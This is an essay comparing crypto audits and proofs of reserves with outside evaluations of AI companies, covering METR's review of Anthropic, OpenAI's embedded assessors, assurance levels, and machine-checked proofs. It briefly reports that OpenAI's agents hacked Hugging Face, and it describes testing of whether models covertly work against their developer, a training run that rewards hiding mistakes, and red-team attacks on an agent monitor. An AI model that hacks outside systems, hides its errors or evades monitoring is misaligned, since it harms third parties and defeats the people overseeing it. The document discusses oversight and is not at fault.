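Roberts is probably right about the end of 2025. KPMG had to look at debts as well as assets, and it has far more to lose from a bad opinion than the small firms that used to work for crypto companies. The opinion also gives some assurance about the end of 2024, because an auditor can't vouch for a year's profits without checking the figures the year started with.

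The 2025 audit doesn't cover earlier years. Tether may have been sound from 2020 to 2023, but only snapshots support that, and the CFTC's findings for 2016 to 2019 still stand. The suspicion that Roberts calls a conspiracy theory was largely correct about the missing dollars in those years. The audit also doesn't show full backing on every day of 2025, because the balance sheet describes only December 31. A large shortfall in June would have left traces in the year's cash flows, but the opinion doesn't rule one out.

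If Tether's liabilities are close to the $183 billion of USDT in circulation, a fall of about 3.6 percent in the value of its reserves would use up the $6.8 billion cushion. How likely that is depends on what the reserves consist of. The public can't check this in the audited accounts, because Tether has published neither the accounts nor KPMG's letter, according to The Defiant's *Tether Clears First Full Audit From KPMG Without Publishing the Statements*. The opinion also covers only Tether's main company in El Salvador, and KPMG followed the AICPA's standards rather than the PCAOB standards that a new US law sets for stablecoin companies with an American license.

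Prager Metis's opinions on FTX used the same standard wording as KPMG's on Tether. Favorable audit opinions almost always do, so outsiders' good reasons to trust KPMG more come from its reputation and the months it spent on the job.

Investors rather than customers seem to have got Tether to commission the audit. Customers kept buying USDT for more than a decade without an audit, but when Tether tried to raise up to $20 billion, some of the investors it approached declined because it didn't have one. FTX also wanted its audits for investors.

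### A proof of reserves with four accounts

After FTX failed in November 2022, customers of other exchanges wanted to know whether their money was still there. Several exchanges responded with a proof of reserves, which shows that an exchange controls certain assets at one moment and sometimes compares those assets with what it owes customers. It can be quicker than an audit, and customers can do part of the checking themselves.

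The method uses hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from data. The same data always gives the same code, and any change gives a different one. With a good hash program, it is impractical to find two sets of data with the same code.

If an exchange has four accounts, with 5 bitcoins in Ana's, 3 in Ben's, 10 in Cleo's and none in Dev's, it owes its customers 18 bitcoins.

1. The exchange makes a hash for each account from the customer's identity, a secret number and the balance.
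2. It joins Ana's entry to Ben's by adding their balances, which gives 8, and hashing the two codes and balances together. It does the same for Cleo and Dev, which gives 10.
3. It joins the two pairs in the same way. This gives a total of 18 and a single final code, called the root, and the exchange publishes both.
4. It shows that it controls at least 18 bitcoins by signing a message with the private keys to them.
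5. It sends Ana the code and balance for Ben's account, without his name, and the code and subtotal for the other pair. She repeats the calculation. If she gets the published root, her 5 bitcoins are part of the 18.

The structure is called a hash tree. Each round of joining halves the number of entries, so an exchange with a million customers needs about 20 rounds, and Ana would have only about 20 entries to check.

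If the exchange leaves Cleo out, its total drops to 8, but Cleo can notice when she looks for her balance. This protection depends on customers checking. If a random 1 percent of customers check and the exchange omits 100 customers, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody notices (0.99^100). With 500 omissions, the chance falls below 1 percent. But a dishonest exchange would pick customers who are unlikely to check, such as those who haven't logged in for years.

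An exchange can cheat more neatly by giving a fake customer a negative balance. Suppose it has spent 7 of its customers' bitcoins, so it has 11 and owes 18. If it invents a customer, Dev, with a balance of −7, the customer balances add up to 11, the same as what it has.

| Account | Honest tree | Doctored tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 |
| Cleo | 10 | 10 |
| Dev | 0 | −7 |
| Total the exchange says it owes | 18 | 11 |

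Ana checks her entry and finds her 5 bitcoins. She and Ben both see a subtotal of 3 for the other pair, which looks ordinary. The exchange then signs for its 11 bitcoins and appears to have everything it owes. Only Cleo could spot the problem, because her half of the calculation includes Dev's −7. A careful cheat would pair Dev with someone who never checks, or with another invented customer.

Alameda was a real company, but its negative balance on FTX could have hidden a shortfall in the same way. If Alameda owes the exchange 7 bitcoins, the exchange still owes Ana, Ben and Cleo the full 18. Subtracting Alameda's debt from that total makes sense only if Alameda can pay it. A reviewer with the full list of accounts can avoid understating what the exchange owes by counting every negative balance as zero.

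An exchange that lists its customers honestly can still hide that it borrowed some of its coins. It could borrow 7 bitcoins in the morning, sign for all 18 at noon and return the loan in the evening, much as Bitfinex's money arrived at Tether before the review. It could also borrow them for a year, and the debt wouldn't appear in the tree because the lender isn't a customer. If the exchange then goes bankrupt, the lender may have a claim to the same coins as Ana.

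An honest proof of reserves would have exposed FTX, because by mid-2022 Alameda owed it billions of dollars of customers' money and FTX could not have signed for coins it no longer had. But FTX itself would have built the Merkle tree of customer balances, so it could have left some balances out.

### Mazars withdraws and the regulator warns

The accounting firm Mazars did proof-of-reserves work for Binance, Crypto.com and KuCoin. In December 2022, shortly after its South African arm had reported on Binance, Mazars withdrew the report and stopped working with crypto companies. It said publicly that it had "concerns regarding the way these reports are understood", and that they were neither assurance nor an audit opinion. It did not say it had found a mistake in the figures. Armanino also stopped auditing crypto companies, after eight years, according to Inside Public Accounting's *PCAOB Warning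 to Investors*.

Binance told Quartz that all four of the largest accounting firms had turned it down. Quartz suggests that they may have objected to the kind of job, since in a proof of reserves the client tells the accountant what to do. If so, the refusals are weak evidence about Binance's finances. They explain why an exchange that wanted a quick report ended up with a smaller firm. McKenna thought a smaller firm would have fewer internal rules about taking on such a client.

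The PCAOB's *Investor Advisory* (2023), which sets out the views of its investor-protection staff, warned that such reports give no "meaningful assurance". The staff's reasons match the ways to cheat in the four-account example. The accountants probably don't look at everything the company owes or check whether it borrowed the assets, and the company can lend the assets out the next day. In one common arrangement, called agreed-upon procedures, management decides what the accountants will do, and the accountants report the results without saying whether the steps were enough. Management can also decide whether to publish the report, so an exchange can withhold an embarrassing result.

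The staff's phrase "no meaningful assurance" is a little harsh. A signature from the right private keys does prove control of the coins, and an accountant who misses a debt can still be right about the assets. But the staff were writing for customers who wanted to know whether they would get their money back, and a count of assets that leaves out debts isn't much use for answering that.

### When a check was informative

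Anyone reading a report on a company's finances should first check which companies and accounts it covers, because a group can publish healthy accounts for one company while another has the debts. They should also check what period it covers and whether the company knew the dates in advance. The accountants need access to bank statements, contracts and account lists, not just management's description of them. They have to examine liabilities as well as assets, including money owed to people who aren't customers. And they should choose the questions themselves, because a company with something to hide can leave out the question that would reveal it.

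Prager Metis's audits of FTX did well on most of these points. They covered nearly three years and were supposed to include debts, and the auditors could ask whatever they liked. The auditors had the documents showing that customers' cash went to Alameda, but didn't understand the business well enough to see what those documents meant, and so the audits failed. A full audit by an incompetent firm can be worse than a limited report that states its limits, because readers reasonably expect more from an audit.

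Even a competent auditor depends on the client's cooperation. She can refuse to sign if a company withholds a contract, but she can't force anyone to hand it over or testify. New York got 2.5 million pages after issuing a subpoena, and Wang explained the code when he was facing up to 50 years in prison. Auditors would have caught some of this earlier if they had asked better questions, but a company determined to deceive them can lie in its answers.

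These conditions also apply, with changes, to outside evaluations of AI companies. A danger that the developer didn't ask the evaluator to look for is the equivalent of an unrecorded debt.

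## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Staff of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement came from AI helping to build the next model. If AI does much of a company's research, the company may build new models faster than its safety staff can understand them. Outsiders can't tell whether this is happening from the models on sale, because a developer can use a model internally long before releasing it, or never release it.

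### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and training compute. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the access was better than METR had expected, though Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them.

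The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Models were dated by when most employees could first use them, so that unreleased models could be placed on the same timeline as released ones. METR then compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025, and found that it rose 1.9 times as fast afterward.

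The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio was 1.4. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

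METR had evidence besides the index, and most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those with results that somebody can grade. An AI that solves more of these may still be poor at deciding which experiment to run next.

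Working out the cause was harder. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't responsible. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may also not speed up research by as much, since a person who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait a week for the results.

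METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October. If progress is running at 2.0 times its old rate, AI contributes 0.8 of the extra 1.0. Without AI the rate would be about 1.2, so AI raises it by a factor of roughly 1.7 rather than doubling it. If the true rate is 3 times the old one, the factor is 2.1, and if it is 1.3 times, the factor is only 1.2.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

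Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published. According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions and say where they depended on redacted information. It also listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe. According to Bot Mutiny, these were key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

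Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, because a list of techniques that had doubled a company's rate of progress would be very useful to its rivals, and if fast progress is dangerous, helping them would add to the danger. But the redactions could also hide something embarrassing, and readers must rely on METR to tell them whether they do. Readers need to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, because much of the hidden evidence had, according to METR, "multiple plausible interpretations".

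Investors in an ordinary company also read the auditor's opinion without seeing the files behind it. But a regulator can demand those files, which is how the SEC learned that FTX's auditors had dealt with Alameda's borrowing in one line. No regulator routinely inspects METR's files to check whether the evidence supports what it published.

Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. If a company withdrew its bank statements halfway through a financial audit, the auditor would have to qualify its opinion or refuse to give one. METR took the closest step available to it by telling readers that the check had not happened.

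### A factor of just under two

The most useful result of the access may have been a comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report, since METR could read both. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

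METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the private figures for one leading indicator. That is less than two, so the public sentence was literally accurate. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more, and it was right. A reader of the public version would have pictured a company some way short of doubling its pace, while the company thought it might already have more than doubled it.

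The factor is relevant to Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been harsher in May about Anthropic's February report, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The February report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

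On November 10, five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". So METR and Anthropic still differ about the July models. Anthropic may have been planning the announcement anyway, but by then METR had publicly reached much the same conclusion in a detailed outside review.

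### OpenAI's four assessors

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehavior, argues for this access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators have often seen a model only in its final form, shortly before release. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, and the risk also depends on whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model is running. Apollo argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem that led to OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

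OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four outside groups. The table gives each group's task and a notable term of its work.

| Assessor | What it examines | A notable term |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models would covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
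| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | The internals of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce has published its conditions in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members and can ask for non-public information to be redacted. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will get the full, unredacted findings.

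Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the strictest term bars it from publishing any results about that model. This removes much of the point of working inside the company, because other researchers can already test the models that OpenAI sells. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not "employee-like".

Apollo has a different restriction. It can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it another way. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that an early training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Apollo could look for the run in the training records. If it found nothing and OpenAI refused to attest to the remark, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule is defensible because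 people misremember things and gossip. But it also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence most likely to reveal what the records leave out.

Critics soon said that this was less than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who thought it fell far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily picked credible groups, but said that the program did not meet Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4, Apollo was saying that the limits on its access might leave it unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

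METR's newer terms at Anthropic are more generous. Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, METR gets continuing access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

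These categories are much narrower than "any non-public information", the rule for METR's November assessment. METR's next assessment will show whether they make a difference. Anthropic's main reason for redacting information in November was that it "could accelerate other AI developers", and a broad reading of "architecture" could cover much of that information.

Evaluators can find real faults even with restricted access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this. Evaluators could check the patches on a second visit, if OpenAI agrees to one.

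### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in what the auditor has to take on trust when checking a claim, such as a developer's claim that it has never trained a model in a way that rewards hiding its reasoning.

- **Level 1.** The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one system. She might test the model and read a summary of how the company trained it, trusting that the summary is right.
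- **Level 2.** She sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole. She might read the training records and question the engineers, but she would still be trusting that nobody had left out a relevant run.
- **Level 3.** She takes still less for granted and examines the full range of systems and procedures. She might check the list of training runs against the use of every computer the company has declared. An elaborate deception could still get past her.
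- **Level 4.** She can rule out any deception big enough to matter. For this claim, that would include a secret training run on computers the company never mentioned.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best current practice at level 1. They recommended level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say nobody can do a level 3 or level 4 audit yet because the necessary technical methods and organizations don't exist.

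METR's work at Anthropic has since gone somewhat beyond level 1. METR compared public statements with private ones, questioned the people involved and used data on unreleased models. But it examined one kind of risk rather than the whole company, one planned check did not happen, and METR could not independently confirm that the scores were complete. The work is probably best described as level 2 access applied to a level 1 subject. Transluce's six weeks with a selection of OpenAI's tests are closer to an ordinary level 1.

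None of these arrangements would reliably catch a developer determined to deceive. In 2025, after reviewing an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a company trying to game the review. FTX's auditors had such a client, but there is no sign that Anthropic is one. A company planning to deceive METR would hardly have given it a private report that contradicted the tone of the public one. Still, the November assessment is believable because Anthropic chose to cooperate.

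Many of the paper's writers work for organizations that would do the auditing, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have an interest in more audits. They rate current practice at the lowest level, which is more credible because it is unflattering to their own work.

### Who chooses the evaluator

METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data. Transluce isn't taking a fee from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. The evaluators do better on payment than accountants, who normally get their fees from the companies they audit. METR can afford to work without fees. In August it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

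But even an evaluator that doesn't need a developer's money needs the developer's permission to work inside the company. METR noted in its assessment that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can remove its evaluators.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and close personal ties to the people it would be checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. By comparison, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would generally have to stay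 off that client's audit.

The November assessment also had a conflict of interest. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic, got an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Accountants' rules would have required taking the person off the job during the talks. Such conflicts are harder to manage in AI because so few people understand the systems well enough to evaluate them, and developers want to hire the same people. Excluding everyone with friends at an AI company might leave only evaluators who understand AI as poorly as Prager Metis understood FTX.

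Gyges is right that METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything, but an evaluator can be a weaker kind of "meaningful check" without that power. METR found a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements and published it, which a captured evaluator would have had good reason to avoid.

Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to make evaluators more independent. Evaluators would disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. Standard contracts would keep companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and a body modeled on the PCAOB would audit the auditors.

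Under a more ambitious proposal, the government would license private verifiers and each developer would hire one. Supporters point out that governments write rules slowly and lack the staff to inspect frontier models themselves, while private firms could specialize, compete and update their tests every few months. Developers would get a predictable process, and a verifier that missed serious problems could lose its license.

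The weakness is that developers still choose and pay their verifiers. If one licensed verifier demands three months and access to internal models, and another wants three weeks and a questionnaire, many developers will prefer the second. FTX similarly found an auditor after other firms had declined the work. The threat of losing a license helps only if the regulator can tell a careless verifier from a good one, which takes much of the expertise the government was assumed to lack.

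The Institute for Law and AI has published an objection to licensed private verifiers and proposes compulsory insurance instead. Like a verifier, an insurer has the developer as a customer, but if it checks badly and an accident follows, it pays for the damage. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, which is an expected cost of $10 million a year. If better safeguards cut the chance to 1 in 5,000, the expected cost falls to $2 million, and the insurer can offer the developer a discount of up to $8 million, enough to pay for a serious audit.

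The incentive shrinks if the policy covers only part of the damage. With a limit of $500 million, the same safeguards reduce the insurer's expected cost from $500,000 to $100,000 a year, and a $400,000 saving won't buy much auditing. No insurer could pay for the worst disasters that AI developers describe, and nobody has the accident records needed to price the cover. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers have been asking governments to rule on whether policies may exclude AI risks, so at least some would rather not sell this cover. Compulsory insurance therefore looks more promising for moderate and fairly frequent harms than for rare catastrophes, which most of the evaluators described here are looking for.

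### Duties to audit, report and tell the truth

Some of these arrangements are becoming compulsory. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. At the federal level, developers have so far only pledged voluntarily, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

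If Anthropic keeps improving its models at twice the old rate, it will make about four years' worth of its earlier progress in the two years before the first Illinois audit is due. Annual audits also suit AI less well than they suit balance sheets. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse automatically when a new release or a serious incident breaks those conditions.

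Other duties don't depend on an auditor. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. These laws make a developer report certain events that an evaluator might never have thought to ask about. But they work only if the developer notices the incident and recognizes it as one.

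California's law also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also protects employees who report such dangers, which matters because an employee can contradict a company's account without waiting for an evaluator to ask the right question. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that OpenAI's latest firings expose the risks of self-policing. Koch is an advocate who helps AI whistleblowers for a living, but the basic worry is sound, because employees who expect to lose their jobs for speaking up will often keep quiet even if a court might later award compensation.

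The oldest of the legal duties is that a company selling securities can't lie to the people who buy them. Terraform was held liable under this duty, and the SEC is now using it against Nate's founder. Anthropic's amended filing makes the duty stricter. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a material falsehood in its registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can generally escape liability only by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

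A statement about what a company "expects" from its future models is an opinion, and a mistaken opinion isn't automatically unlawful. But the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would want. If Anthropic had put "not yet by a factor of 2" in its filing while privately thinking it plausible that it had passed that factor, the filing would have been much harder to defend.

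Investor law is designed to protect investors, but a false claim about a safeguard might endanger people who never owned a share. Shareholders could profit from such a claim for years. A privately funded developer also has fewer investors to answer to and fewer documents to file than a publicly traded one.

### An opinion without a standard

METR's work at Anthropic compares well with a sound financial audit on access to original evidence, and very well on competence. METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, although Anthropic could refuse requests and decide what readers saw. OpenAI's assessors also know their subject, but OpenAI has more say over what they examine. None of the assessments covers a whole company, so an evaluator can report favorably on one training run while a problem develops in another.

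Transluce will document its terms according to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for disclosing working conditions, so readers will be able to see who restricted what. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An accountant who takes over an audit can redo her predecessor's work from the files, but two evaluators of the same model may use different prompts, tools and amounts of computation, and reach different answers without either making a mistake.

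Evaluators also have no agreed standard for what a favorable opinion would mean, whereas accountants have a definition of fair presentation and established practice for deciding which errors are material. In August, METR and Anthropic worked from the same figures, and both accepted that 1.97 was below 2, but they disagreed about whether reporting only that was fair to the reader. The auditors Illinois wants by 2028 will have no rule for settling such disagreements unless someone writes one first.

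## Claims that can be checked without trusting the claimant

An evaluator needs an AI company's permission to investigate from the inside. A few kinds of claim can be checked without that permission, because the claimant can provide something that anyone can test. Bitcoin has relied on this kind of check since 2009.

### What the Bitcoin network checks

When Ana sends Ben one bitcoin, every computer that keeps the full list of transactions checks her digital signature, which only someone with her private key could have made. It also checks that she hasn't already spent the coin. A cheap laptop can do this in well under a second, and nobody has to know who Ana is or whether she is honest.

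The network adds transactions to the list in batches called blocks, and producing a block deliberately takes a lot of computation. Competitors called miners look for a number that, hashed together with the block, gives a code below a set limit. (Exchanges use the same sort of hashes in a proof of reserves.) Nobody knows a better method than guessing. Suppose each place in the code can hold any of 16 symbols, and the code must start with four zeros. A miner then needs 16⁴, or 65,536, guesses on average, but anyone can check the winning number with one calculation. In 2025, Bitcoin miners needed more than 10²³ guesses per block, and checking the winning number still took one calculation. Anyone rewriting an old entry would have to redo all that work and overtake the rest of the network.

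The check covers only the list. It can't show whether a thief had copied Ana's key, or whether a transfer paid for anything, as with Chai's copied payments. Crypto programmers call this gap between the list and the outside world the oracle problem. If a smart contract depends on the price of wheat, somebody has to supply the price, and users again have to trust that person.

Putting AI test results on a blockchain would therefore fix very little. The network could confirm that a developer posted a score of 90 percent on Tuesday, but not that the developer's model achieved that score.

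### What Lean checks

A mathematical proof can be checked without trusting its author because all the evidence is on the page. Checking it can still take experts a long time. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took months to verify, according to SiliconANGLE.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author states a theorem and spells out every step, and a fairly small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the author. Programmers have also written separate checkers for the same proofs, in case the kernel has a bug.

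Writing such a proof used to be time-consuming and error-prone even for experts, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude took about eleven days in August 2026 to produce a complete Lean proof of the theorem. By November, a newer model needed 30 hours.

Someone who can't follow the mathematics can still look for two warning signs. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, which is useful in a draft but leaves the proof incomplete. It also lets the author add axioms, which are statements the proof assumes. Anthropic's Fermat proof contains no "sorry" and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

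Mintpath's software package *p-neq-np-lean* shows why the axioms matter. Mintpath advertises it as a "machine-verified proof" that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some puzzles are quick to check but not quick to solve. The problem is still open. The package has no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, but it adds two axioms, described as classical results with published proofs. They may be, but Lean hasn't checked them. If either is slightly wrong as written, the proof could be worthless and Lean would still accept it.

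### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted a famous conjecture about a puzzle called 3-SAT. Suppose Ana is planning a party under conditions such as "Ben comes, or Cleo comes, or Dev stays home". Each condition has three parts, at least one of which must hold. Checking a guest list against the conditions is quick, but finding a list that satisfies them all may not be. Each extra guest doubles the number of possible lists, so *n* guests give 2^*n* lists, or about a billion for 30 guests.

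Methods faster than trying every list have existed for decades, and before October the best took roughly 1.31^*n* steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that such improvements have a limit. Under the hypothesis, there is a fixed number *c* above zero such that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. *Satisfiability* sets out both this hypothesis and a stronger version.

OpenAI released its refutation on October 26 with a Lean proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The exponent in the title grows more slowly than *n*, so it eventually drops below any fixed fraction of *n*. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

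Only a proof could have settled this, because running a program on parties of 50 guests gives almost no evidence of how it behaves as the number of guests grows without limit. The result is also about that unlimited growth, so it doesn't mean that anyone can now plan parties faster. A hypothetical method that needs 2^(1000√*n*) steps would refute the hypothesis, but it would be slower than trying every list for any party of fewer than a million people.

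### What a correct proof leaves open

Lean checks the proof of the statement in the file, but a person has to check that this statement matches the one in the announcement. For example, a theorem about running time needs a definition of a "step". If the definition counted a search through every possible assignment of the variables as a single step, an author could prove that 3-SAT can be solved in one step, and Lean would accept the proof. Reading the definitions is much less work than reading the proof, but it requires knowledge of the subject.

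The simpler human proofs use the definitions researchers already work with, so they support the theorem as people understand it, not just the version in OpenAI's file.

Checking that the formal statement matches the claim is harder when the subject is physics. Also on October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The theorem is half of a million-dollar prize problem, and the other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. A headline saying that OpenAI had solved the whole problem would have been false, even though the Lean file was sound.

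The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Lean can't detect this, because its kernel checks whether a proof is valid, not where its ideas came from. It also can't show how much of a proof came from a mathematician and how much from a model. The mathematician Levent Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" on a proof they worked on together (quoted in Willison, 2026). As with the spanning-tree paper, the remark is credible because it gives credit away, but readers still have to take his word for it.

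A proof also doesn't show how well the model does on other problems. Measuring that requires a list of problems fixed in advance, like Adamczewski and Bloom's.

### Vulnerabilities too dangerous to describe

Unlike a mathematical proof, the details of a flaw in widely used software could help criminals if published. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld their details. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding them made some of their claims hard to verify.

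flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the model's 244-page system card had no count or list of newly found flaws and no false-positive rate. The figure of "thousands" came from the launch posts.

Some outsiders could check part of the claim at once. Anthropic described a few flaws that programmers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. It also gave the model to roughly 50 organizations, including Microsoft and Apple, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). Those organizations could test it on their own software. Everyone else had to wait for the remaining flaws to be fixed before checking the rest of the claim.

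### How a commitment works

Anthropic published commitments for the flaws it couldn't describe. A commitment is a short code that lets its author prove later that a document existed in the same form when the code was published.

Suppose a locksmith discovers on March 1 that the soda company's vending machines have a bad lock. She wants credit for the discovery but doesn't want to help thieves.

1. She writes a report and adds a long random number at the end.
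2. She hashes the file and publishes only the hash, say in a newspaper.
3. She tells the soda company, which replaces the locks by June.
4. She publishes the file. Anyone can hash it and compare the result with the code in the March newspaper.

If she had changed a single comma since March, the codes wouldn't match. The random number protects a short message. Without it, if the file contained only "the lock on model 7 is bad" and the company made 20 models, a thief could hash all 20 possible sentences and see which one matched.

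Until June, the hash shows readers only that the locksmith has some file, which could contain anything. Carlini and colleagues point out in a footnote that their own committed files "could be empty".

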